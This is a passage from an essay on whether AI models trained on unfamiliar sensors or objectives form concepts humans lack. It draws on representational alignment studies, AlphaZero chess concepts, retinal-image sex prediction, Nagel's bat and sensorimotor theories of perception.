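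As the collection grew, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. A bigger collection makes the test harder for any two models, but scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models fell much less. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed stable.

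The "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was still fairly coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. It might mean only that both models put cars near other cars. The final score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but two models with the same representation would agree at every scale.

Newer language models don't clearly continue the upward trend either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 of them with the original 1,024 pictures. Agreement with vision models levelled off among the strongest language models when the team ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when the team ranked them by how well they predict text.

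Short captions leave out most of what is in a picture, which could explain the low agreement. The team had Google's Gemini write longer descriptions of a standard set of photographs, up to 500 words each, and compared how models ranked all pairs of photographs by similarity. Longer captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words. By then, agreement between vision and language was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between closely matched vision models. It was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept just the three strongest directions of variation in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker ones. Those weaker directions can't be just noise, because models of the same type agree about them.

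This is good evidence for the umwelt hypothesis, which predicts that the differences will be systematic. Koepke and colleagues describe the two types of model as having overlapping umwelten. But some of the gap may come from the limits of what Gemini can put into words, since 500 words can't record the exact texture of a dog's coat. The split between coarse and fine also isn't clean, because within a single class of object, agreement between the two types reached 77% to 85% of the level among vision models, a higher share than for the full set of photographs. And a structure that only vision models share could easily be something people have a name for, such as the pose of a car.

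### Galaxies through different instruments

Astronomy offers a test with less familiar sensors, because several telescopes often record the same galaxy. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of models using images from two ground-based surveys, infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope, and spectra from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI).

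They first trained linear probes on 45,000 galaxies to predict three properties:

- redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands, which indicates its distance
- the total mass of its stars
- how fast it forms new stars for its mass

Larger models generally did better. The researchers then measured agreement, using the shuffling correction. The neighbour score tended to be higher when a model's representation predicted the three properties better, but CKA showed no clear trend. This held for comparisons between models of different designs and between representations of the same galaxies from different instruments.

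To check whether physics explained the agreement, the researchers removed from 21 pairs of models the directions that the probes had used. Agreement fell in every pair, but not when they removed random directions instead. So the models agree partly because they encode properties that astronomers already use.

Nearly all the models, however, had learned from ordinary photographs, some with text as well, and only two had trained mainly on astronomical data. The researchers turned each telescope image into a three-colour composite, with three wavelength bands, some of them infrared, in place of red, green and blue. When they compared two telescopes, they ran both sets of images through the same network. Agreement might therefore reflect how a network designed for everyday photographs processes images, as well as the nature of galaxies.

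The comparison with spectra avoids most of these problems, because a separate model, Specformer, processed the spectra, and Borrell and colleagues say it had never received an image. Image models that scored higher on the physics probes also agreed slightly more with Specformer. An increase of 0.1 in a model's average probe score went with about half a percentage point more agreement between images and spectra, compared with about six points more between ground-based and Webb images.

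DINOv3, a family of vision models, showed the opposite trend. Its smaller models learn to imitate a single large one, called the teacher. From the smallest of these students to the largest, agreement with the teacher on ground-based images rose from 25% to 29%, while average agreement with other families fell from 24% to 15%. Yet the larger students predicted the physical properties about as well as the smaller ones, or better. This is hard to explain if every good model converges on the same representation, but easy to explain if models converge when they have the same training target.

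### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models whose inputs are more varied. Some take the positions of atoms in space, and others take a molecule written as text, such as "CCO" for ethanol. Others work with proteins or are general language models.

Text models and atom-position models agreed more about small molecules than Huh and colleagues' vision and language models did about pictures. This fits the idea that shared information limits how much models can agree. The text lists which atoms are bonded, which largely determines the shape of the small, stable molecules in this test. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best of these pairs.

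Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors had representations closer to the best model's. The pattern was similar for small molecules, but the researchers used a global measure on only 1,000 of them, so the width of the networks may have inflated some scores.

One family of models, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but agreed only weakly with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it is stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists. They base this on the best model outperforming it on a more varied set of molecules. MACE-OFF was trained on small organic molecules, while most of its rivals were trained on materials. Under the umwelt hypothesis, it would instead be a model well suited to a narrower range of data.

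Training data generally affected how much models agreed. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data agreed more than models with the same design, and the weaker models made different errors.

The team then gave the models large molecules unlike anything most of them had trained on. Nearly all performed badly, yet their representations contained almost the same limited information. The representations now grouped by model design rather than by training data. Models can agree like this without learning much. Two models that recorded only the number of atoms in a molecule would agree perfectly about which molecules are alike, but neither could distinguish a drug from a poison with the same number of atoms. High agreement is therefore a sign of a good representation only if the models also perform well.

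### What an alignment score can miss

A high score doesn't rule out features that only one model has. Suppose one model receives video of a riverbed and another receives the electrical signals an elephantnose fish would sense there. Both might group the objects into stones, plants and larvae. The electrical model could also separate living larvae from dead ones by their capacitance. On video, a dead larva might look the same as a living one that isn't moving. If the test included only living larvae, the two models could score a perfect 1, and adding a few dead ones would hardly change the score.

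Global measures can also miss features that only one model has. If 90% of the variation in each model's similarities came from features both models have, and 10% from features of its own, the correlation between the two sets of similarities would be 0.9, which most researchers would call strong agreement. Bosch and colleagues make the related point that two models can have the same average score against a brain because each does well on different pictures.

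Low scores can also be misleading, because two models can have the same concepts but weight them differently. If both encode size and colour but one gives size ten times the weight, their nearest neighbours for the same item will often differ.

Even perfect agreement between models doesn't show what they are responding to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state usually occurs when there is a dog but sometimes when there is a horse in bad light, what makes it stand for "dog" rather than "dog or badly lit horse"? Correlation alone can't settle that. In the riverbed example, one model might recognise larvae by shape and the other by electric colour. Their neighbours would match until the riverbed contained something with a larva's electric colour but not its shape, such as a buried capacitor.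 Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the system uses an internal state, which alignment scores don't measure.

The tests on pictures, galaxies and matter can therefore detect shared structure, but they were not designed to find structure that only one model has. To find it, researchers could train several copies of one network on ordinary colour images and several more on hyperspectral images of the same places, with the same objective. They would then search for pairs of places that every hyperspectral copy distinguishes but no colour copy does. Repeating this with larger networks would show whether such differences shrink, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts wherever the colour images contain the necessary information.

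Bosch and colleagues suggest moving further from human data by modelling smell and echolocation. Changing one constraint at a time would also help. If two groups of models had the same sensor but different objectives, any lasting difference between them would have to come from the objectives.

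## New access to facts versus new concepts

If every hyperspectral model could separate two places that no colour model can tell apart, the hyperspectral models would have access to a difference that colour models and human eyes miss. Concluding that the hyperspectral models have concepts people can't have would take two further assumptions. The first is that a learner that senses a difference builds a concept from it, though Uexküll's example of the tick suggests otherwise. The second is that nobody can have the concept without sensing the difference. "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" is often read as support for this second assumption.

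### The bat's experience and the bat's concepts

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that an animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. Bat sonar doesn't work like any human sense, so people have little reason to think they can imagine how it feels. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel concluded that there may be facts "beyond the reach of human concepts".

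The facts he meant were about experience. In his view, people lack a concept of how sonar feels to the bat, but this implies nothing about how the bat sorts the things it perceives. A bat could use an experience that nobody can imagine to make the ordinary judgment that a moth is 1.2 metres away, while a robot with no experience at all could sort echoes into groups that nobody has named. McGinn makes a similar distinction in *Bat Science*. Biologists have learned a great deal about bats' anatomy, evolution and physiology, and psychologists understand bats about as well as they understand other animals, but nobody knows what the bat's sensations are like.

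Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences in terms that someone who had never had them could understand. He thought the structure of perception might be easier to describe this way than its quality. A record of which objects a dolphin confuses when using sonar is arguably a small start on such a description.

The philosopher Kathleen Akins was more optimistic. *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993) uses neuroscience to argue that objective study brings people closer to an animal's point of view, and might even show that bats don't have one. If a bat's brain mostly runs short routines that turn certain echoes into certain movements, there may be no experience to imagine. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* replies that the evidence doesn't show that bats work this way, and the pipistrelles that found their way home over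 several kilometres also seem to need more than short routines. Akins and her critic disagree about what bats' brains do, but both accept that such evidence bears on whether a bat has a point of view.

### Senses that serve the animal

Akins later questioned whether senses represent properties of the world at all. The main example in "Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States" (1996) is the skin's sense of temperature. People have separate receptors for warmth and cold, in proportions that vary across the body, and these receptors respond strongly to change. So lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in ice water and cool to one that has just been in a hot bath. This would make a thermometer useless, but the skin helps to protect the body, and for that purpose a sudden change, or heat on a vulnerable spot, matters more than the exact temperature. Akins called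 such senses narcissistic because they register how things affect the animal rather than how things are.

If that is right, it may be an overstatement even to say that the turtle senses the magnetic field. Its nervous system might register something closer to "wrong way" or "food soon". This makes unfamiliar groupings more likely, because a sense that serves a turtle's needs won't necessarily group things as physicists do. It also weakens the link between sensing something and having a concept of it. People, for example, didn't get their precise concept of temperature from their skin alone.

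### Reasoning through instruments

Thermometers have revealed things that no one can see. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel wanted to know how much heat each colour of sunlight carries. His thermometer rose most just beyond the red end of the spectrum, where there was no visible light, and so he discovered infrared. A year later Johann Ritter found that silver chloride darkened fastest just beyond the violet end, which was the first evidence of ultraviolet.

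With the neutrino, the concept came before any kind of access. When certain atomic nuclei decay, each gives off an electron. Physicists expected these electrons always to have the same energy, but they don't. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carries off the rest:

energy of unseen particle = energy released − energy of electron

Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, releases 18.6 keV (thousand electronvolts) when it decays, shared almost entirely between an electron and an unseen particle, the neutrino. If the electron gets 6 keV, the neutrino gets about 12.6. Physicists worked with the neutrino for 26 years before Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines announced that they had detected it. Until then, physicists understood it entirely through its relations to things they already had concepts of, such as energy and electric charge.

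The instrument argument generalises from such cases. People reason well about ultraviolet, magnetic fields and neutrinos without sensing them, so they don't need to sense a thing to have a concept of it. This undermines the idea that a model with an unfamiliar sensor must have concepts people can't grasp. It doesn't refute Nagel, because a physicist can know everything about ultraviolet except how it looks to a hummingbird, and the blind psychologist in the dental chair understood looming long before he felt it.

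The best reply is that people build instruments only for quantities they have already thought of. They built thermometers because they already cared about hot and cold. A model trained on raw data might find a quantity before anyone has thought to measure it. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* (2020) similarly argues that researchers studying medical scans traditionally start with a hypothesis, and that current dogma can limit which hypotheses occur to them.

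The reply is wrong as a claim about what instruments record. Herschel detected infrared without looking for it, and a hyperspectral camera records many patterns that nobody asked for. The reply is much stronger as a claim about what people do with the recordings. They reduce 224 bands to a vegetation index, or a morning's movement to a step count, using summaries they have already thought of. The other patterns are still in the file, so people have access to them but haven't thought to look for them.

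New concepts and new access to facts can each occur without the other. A vegetation index uses infrared light, which people can't see, but it measures roughly how much healthy leaf there is, which any farmer would understand. In chess, people have all the information about the position that the computer has, but the computer may still use concepts that they lack.

### New chess concepts on a familiar board

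AlphaZero learned many of the same concepts as human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many of them from its network with probes, although the program had never seen a human game. Schut, a researcher at Oxford, and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero, then looked for concepts that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a search that made use of how the program chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations, so each decision produces one preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The search went like this:

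1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one of them 75 rating points stronger, prefer different moves. An idea that explains the disagreement is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.
2. Record the network's activations at each move *t*, both along the preferred line (*z*⁺) and along the rejected lines (*z*⁻). Find a list of weights *v* for which *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every move, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. If the plan works by avoiding something, reverse the inequality.
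3. Find other positions where the same *v* separates the preferred line from the rejected ones. These become puzzles for the concept.
4. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. Train it on some of them and test it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
5. Try to rebuild *v* from the network's representations of human games, and then from its representations of AlphaZero's own games. Keep the concept only if AlphaZero's games always give the better fit. This eliminated 27.1% of what was left.

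The last step is a weak test of novelty. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining candidates passed it, and a familiar idea might pass just because AlphaZero used it more often than people do.

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Without being told what the concepts were, each grandmaster tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the program's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

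| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but with results this mixed it should be at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than luck, but it is much less certain than the published error suggests.

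The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues accept that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. Teaching a player one concept and testing them on another would show how much of the improvement was specific to the concept taught.

One concept illustrates the difficulty the players faced. In the first puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. By drawing the pawn forward, this seemingly wasted move weakened Black's king just enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push the pawn in front of its own king, which players usually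 avoid. The grandmaster who studied these positions solved none of the concept's puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Players already have names for each part of these plans, such as "provoking a weakness" and "queen sacrifice". The new part seems to be how and when AlphaZero combines them. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. This concept counts as non-human if no short combination of the old terms captures it, which nobody has tested. Researchers could give some grandmasters a two-sentence description and others the worked examples, then compare how much each group improves.

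The 2023 version of the paper suggests reasons why AlphaZero's play differs from human play. The program learned by playing itself, so it chooses moves as if the replies will be perfect, and winning quickly brings no extra reward. People get tired, simplify winning positions to avoid mistakes, and complicate level ones in the hope that the opponent will slip. AlphaZero also calculates more than people do. None of these differences involves extra information about the board, so a learner's objective and way of practising may be enough to produce unfamiliar concepts without a new sensor.

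### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Doctors have looked at living retinas since the 1850s, but until recently nobody thought a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye, showed whether the patient was a man or a woman. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017 preprint, published 2018), Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the networks rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. Their age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average.

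The network in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, scored 93% on photographs from UK Biobank but classified only 78.6% of photographs from elsewhere correctly. Some of its skill may depend on the camera or the group of patients, but much of it carries over.

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most influenced their network. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they couldn't show which features of those areas mattered. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to identify those features in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network on about 3,300 photographs, compared with Poplin's 1.8 million. They then studied its heat maps and photographs altered to make the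 network rate them as more male or more female, and wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that the optic disc is larger in men. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's retinal vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

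The researchers then showed pairs of photographs to 26 ophthalmologists and asked which was the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, their accuracy rose to 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. Years of practice with retinas had evidently not helped the ophthalmologists notice the differences or learn them when taught.

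The five differences don't explain most of what the best networks do. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps between men and women were only 0.19 to 0.30. If the five were independent cues, together they would separate the sexes by

√(0.24² + 0.19² + 0.30² + 0.27² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.55

standard deviations, enough to pick the man's eye in about 65% of pairs. The real figure is probably lower, because three of the five describe the same branching pattern. The participants did slightly better than that, perhaps because they also learned something from the practice pairs that wasn't on the list.

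Measurements that doctors already use can do better. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a combination that included the angles of vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it scored 77.9% in young adults, still well below 97%. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of diabetic patients' eyes in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. The heat maps highlighted the macula, the area of sharpest vision, in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the researchers couldn't say which features were responsible. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind these predictions as elusive.

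As with heart traces, the network may be adding up many weak cues. "Male" and "female" are also human categories, which people supplied as labels. Doctors didn't know which features connect those categories to the photograph. The search for these features also supports the reply to the instrument argument. Earlier studies had suggested that the macula differs between the sexes, but it didn't stand out to Delavari and colleagues when they drew up their guesses in 2023, so they tested little there besides its blood vessels. Any other difference would have been in all 500 photographs without anyone measuring it.

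### Three ways to lack a concept

Saying that humans lack a concept may mean only that nobody has named it yet. Physicists had overlooked the four-particle jet formula, but anyone could calculate it once a search found it. The darker area around men's optic discs is even simpler, since people can understand it from one sentence.

It may also mean that any accurate description would be very long. If a network recognises a man's retina from hundreds of slight differences, a full account might run to many pages. But length depends on the words available. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. That definition is clumsy in English, but in a language that started with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", "green" would need the clumsy definition. Chess players likewise shorten long descriptions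 by naming types of attack. There may also be a short description that nobody has found. Delavari and colleagues mention the sexing of day-old chicks, which seemed to need years of experience. Then researchers explained a simple distinguishing feature to novices, who soon did as well as professionals.

In the strongest sense, a new concept is one that humans could never grasp. In *Alien Structure* (2024), the philosopher Matti Eklund explores how deep such a difference could go by considering languages that differ from human ones in more than vocabulary. People mostly describe the world by picking out things and attributing properties to them, as in "the fish is silver". A new word for electric colour would fit that pattern easily, but an alien language in Eklund's sense would represent the world in some other way. "It is raining" gives a faint idea of this, because there is no thing that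 rains, and one can try to imagine a language in which every sentence worked like that. Eklund is mainly interested in whether such a language might match reality better than human ones do. The possibility of such a language doesn't show that one exists, or that people couldn't learn to use it.

Current tools would probably miss a model that represented the world like this, because sparse autoencoders and the AlphaZero search both look for properties that come in degrees. Applied to a model organised in some other way, they would still produce latents and directions, but these might look like noise or disconnected fragments. The unnamed axis in the IceCube model is not evidence of alien structure, since it is a single direction.

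One objection to the strongest meaning comes from Donald Davidson, who argued in 1974 that nobody could have good evidence that something was a language if none of it could be translated. The objection is weaker for AI models, because researchers can alter a model's internal state and see whether the model still succeeds at new tasks, without first translating anything.

Suppose a model groups inputs in a way that nobody can name, the grouping reappears when researchers retrain the model, and it helps with new tasks. Four experiments would help to show which meaning applies:

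1. Give people descriptions of 10, 100 and 1,000 words and ask them to sort new inputs as the model does. If 10 words are nearly enough, the concept was only unnamed. If people keep improving as the descriptions get longer, it probably needs a long one.
2. Teach other people with examples and feedback but no description. If they learn to sort new inputs, humans can acquire the grouping even if they can't put it into words.
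3. Let a third group use computers, graphs and any instruments they like. Some people may understand a concept perfectly well but be unable to apply it by eye.
4. Train a new network on the examples that the second group received. If it learns the grouping, the examples contained enough information, and people's failure to learn from them needs another explanation.

If people failed the first three and the network passed the fourth, that would be some evidence that humans can't grasp the concept, though a better teacher might still succeed. A single failed lesson is very weak evidence. In the chess study, grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose a different one. The study was also unlikely to find a concept nobody could learn, because the researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another network.

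## Does a model that never acts have an umwelt?

Unlike most of the models discussed so far, AlphaZero acts, and its moves help determine the board it faces next. Evo 2, the Particle Transformer and the hyperspectral models learned from fixed datasets, so nothing they computed during training could affect what they received next. In Uexküll's functional circle, an animal's movements change what it perceives next. By his standard, a model that only receives data has at most a Merkwelt, or perception world, without the Wirkwelt, or action world, needed to complete an umwelt.

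This question matters to the search for non-human concepts only if acting changes which categories a learner forms. Otherwise, it may only be about how to define "umwelt". Two influential theories of perception imply that acting does change those categories.

### What action might add

The psychologist James Gibson argued in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) that animals perceive what their surroundings offer them, for good or ill. He called these offers affordances. A flat, firm surface at knee height affords sitting, so a seat that suits an adult may be too high for a toddler. Gibson thought affordances depended on the animal's body but were still facts about a shared environment, whereas Uexküll placed each animal in a world of its own.

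William Warren measured one in 1984. He asked tall and short men which steps they could climb without using their hands, and both groups drew the line at about the same ratio:

step height / leg length ≈ 0.88

The highest step a person can climb is 79 centimetres for someone with 90-centimetre legs and 66 for someone with 75-centimetre legs. A model trained only on pictures of stairs would have no basis for separating steps above and below either height, because the pictures don't include the legs.

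*A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) goes further and defines the senses by action. O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering a submarine around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has mixed up its cables. The dials and screens no longer make sense, but the engineers can pull each lever, watch what changes, and work out what is connected to what. A brain has a similar problem, because nothing about a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye or the ear.

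O'Regan and Noë argue that sight differs from hearing in how the input changes when the animal moves. A blink interrupts sight but not hearing. Walking forward makes the image on the retina expand, while walking towards a sound mainly makes it louder. They call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies, and think that seeing is exploring the world with a practical mastery of the visual ones. For example, if the eye moves along a long straight line, the input from the line stays the same. This would be true even with a scrambled optic nerve, so an animal could recognise straightness without a picture of the line in its head.

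The theory fits the experience of the people in Bach-y-Rita's dental chair, who felt objects in front of them only when they steered the camera themselves. The compass belt tested the theory more directly, with weaker results. The theory can also apply to machines. One of O'Regan and Noë's examples is a missile that adjusts its course as the image of its target shifts. If the guidance system breaks, the camera still registers the target, but the missile no longer uses the image properly. A passive model is similar to the broken missile, except that it was never connected to anything it could steer.

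### The kitten that was carried

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on this question in 1963. They raised most of their kittens in darkness for the first 8 to 12 weeks, then put them in pairs in a lit, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and bars and pulleys transferred its movements to a small gondola that carried the other. Both kittens got much the same view, but only the first produced it by walking.

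The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. They also avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one half and a deep one under the other. The carried kittens didn't reach out, and stepped onto either side of the cliff. After two days of running freely in a lit room, they passed both tests.

The carried kittens' eyes followed moving objects, so they may have seen properly and lacked only the link between what they saw and how to move their legs. Hein later found that kittens couldn't learn to reach for things by sight until they could guide their walking by sight, which also suggests that they learn specific links between sight and movement in a particular order.

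The carried kittens could move their legs inside the gondola, but this never changed their view, so they may also have learned to ignore what they saw. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that restrained kittens could learn to avoid the deep side if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars going around a track. So self-movement may have helped partly by giving the kittens a reason to pay attention.

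The most relevant detail for AI models is that the carried kitten saw its view change but received no record of the steps that caused the change. Engineers can easily give a passive model both the changing view and the record of steps.

### Finding space with unknown sensors

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, asked what an agent could learn by moving if it knew nothing about its own body. The agent sends out and receives numbers, but it doesn't know which of them come from an eye, or that there is any space outside it.

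The solution builds on an idea from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, which *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) explains with a red ball. If the ball moves a metre away, the input to your eyes changes, but you can restore it by walking a metre in the same direction. If the ball turns blue, no amount of walking will bring back the old input. An agent can therefore pick out changes of position as follows:

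1. Record the current input.
2. Wait for something outside to change the input.
3. Try different movements until the original input returns.

If a movement works, it has compensated for the change. The agent only compares one input with another, so it doesn't need to know what its sensors measure.

The number of independent changes that the agent can compensate for reveals the dimension of the space. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a set of notes on a software version of the method, gives the formula

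*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*

where *p* is the number of independent ways the input can vary when only the agent moves, *e* is the number when only the surroundings change, and *b* is the number when both do. If the agent and its surroundings can produce the same change in the input, *p* + *e* counts it twice and *b* counts it once, so *d* is the number of changes they have in common.

Suppose a microphone and two loudspeakers playing different notes can each slide along the same rail. Moving the microphone varies the input in one way, and moving the loudspeakers varies it in two. When everything moves, the input depends on only two numbers, the distances from the microphone to each loudspeaker. So *d* = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which matches the one way an object can move along a rail. In a space of *n* dimensions, an object can shift in *n* independent directions and rotate in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 independent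 ways. That makes three independent movements on a flat surface and six in ordinary space.

A companion paper, Philipona, O’Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied the idea to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. The researchers scrambled all the signals together into 300 numbers, and did the same to the motor commands. Nine lights moved around the head. The program found 14 ways for the head to vary the input, 27 for the lights (three for each), and 35 for both together:

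*d* = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6

The program found the six kinds of movement possible in ordinary space from numbers that were not labelled as coming from eyes or whiskers. Random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids in an uncoordinated way. When the program used the movements it had found, the head moved as a rigid whole.

The count can include changes that aren't spatial, though. According to the Neurorobotics Project's notes, an agent can compensate for a brighter light by narrowing its pupils. If the rat's lights had all brightened and dimmed together, the program would probably have counted a seventh movement and needed further analysis to separate brightness from position.

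The actions available to an agent also affect the concept of space it forms. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* describes a simulated agent whose retina could slide but not rotate, so it would treat position, but not orientation, as spatial. Within those limits, its notion of displacement worked like a concept, because it could recognise the same displacement whether a circle, a triangle or a star had moved.

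Agents with very different sensors can form the same concept of space, as long as they can move in similar ways. This may be one reason bats, dolphins and people all seem to keep track of where things are. But agents with unfamiliar actions could form different concepts. The same paper describes an agent that lives in a world of pure sound and develops a notion of displacement in pitch. For this agent, a tune "moves" when every note rises by the same amount, which musicians call transposition. An agent that could edit DNA and observe the results might build something like a space out of edits that cancel each other, and people might have no names for the directions in that space.

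### The dispute over the word

Researchers in biosemiotics, the study of how living things use signs, often deny that AI can have an umwelt. Zengiaro (2025), in *For a semiotic of opacity*, writes that AI "can model patterns, but it cannot inhabit worlds". He criticises projects that use AI to decode animal calls, such as Google's DolphinGemma, which predicts the next sound in a sequence of dolphin vocalisations. He argues that a call has meaning for an animal with a body, needs and a place to live, and that a model that turns the call into a string of symbols loses all of that.

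No measurement of a model's representation will settle the part of this objection that is about experience, but another part is more practical. Zengiaro mentions that male crickets' calls vary with temperature, so a female has to take the temperature into account. A model that received only the sound might group one male's calls from a warm night separately from his calls on a cold night. Adding temperature readings might fix that, which suggests that some of what the model lacks is data rather than a body.

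Roboticists have been more willing to borrow Uexküll's terms. Yazıcı (2018), in *The Relevance of Umwelt Theory in Embodied Artificial Intelligence Research*, traces this to Rodney Brooks, who wrote about the Merkwelt of robots in 1986. Brooks thought a robot should deal with the world through its own sensors and motors instead of through a model that people had built for it. Yazıcı also stresses the life-task, which in Uexküll's theory determines what things mean to an organism. This is harder to transfer to robots, because a robot can sense and act in a loop without any task of its own.

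Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt Representation Hypothesis uses the word even more broadly, for constraints such as a model's data, architecture and training objective. This makes the word useful for comparing models, but it drops the loop between perception and action that Uexküll considered essential. The two uses don't really conflict, because a passive model can select some features of the world and ignore others, which is all the hypothesis requires, without having an umwelt in Uexküll's sense. It would be clearer to say that such a model has a Merkwelt, and to keep "umwelt" for systems whose outputs change their later inputs.

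### Learning about action without acting

If action matters to concepts, language models trained only on text should be worst at the parts of a concept that involve the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings included how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience what it refers to through smell, and how much it involves the hands or feet. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on movement.

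The sensorimotor theories predict this, but a simpler explanation is that people seldom write down what their feet do, so text may contain less information about it. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual features, although they hadn't moved a camera or anything else. So at least part of the gap came from missing data.

A passive learner can even learn how to act. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert. Each recording involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causes and effects. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to maximize one of them.

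In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The agent then acted for itself in tests where D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. So the agent had learned how to find causal links that were absent from its training recordings.

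Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, managed something similar in a game where it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered. It got four worked examples covering two of these properties, then had to handle the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results have limits. The agent could experiment after training, and it couldn't work out the causes when it could only observe. The recordings also showed an expert intervening and what happened next, which the carried kitten didn't get to see. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning, and the problems they tested were small. But the experiment refutes the strong claim that a learner has to act during training to learn how to act.

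This also matters for microscope AI, the proposal to study what a model has learned without letting it act. If the model's training data included records of people running experiments, it may have learned how to run them too.

### Comparing models trained on action

Two studies from 2026 look at whether training on action changes a model's representations. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) took a simulated agent that follows instructions such as "pick up the blue key" and compared its representations of 108 instructions with those of language models and vision-language models. The agent and three large language models shared about 70% of each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about 14% expected by chance. They take this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

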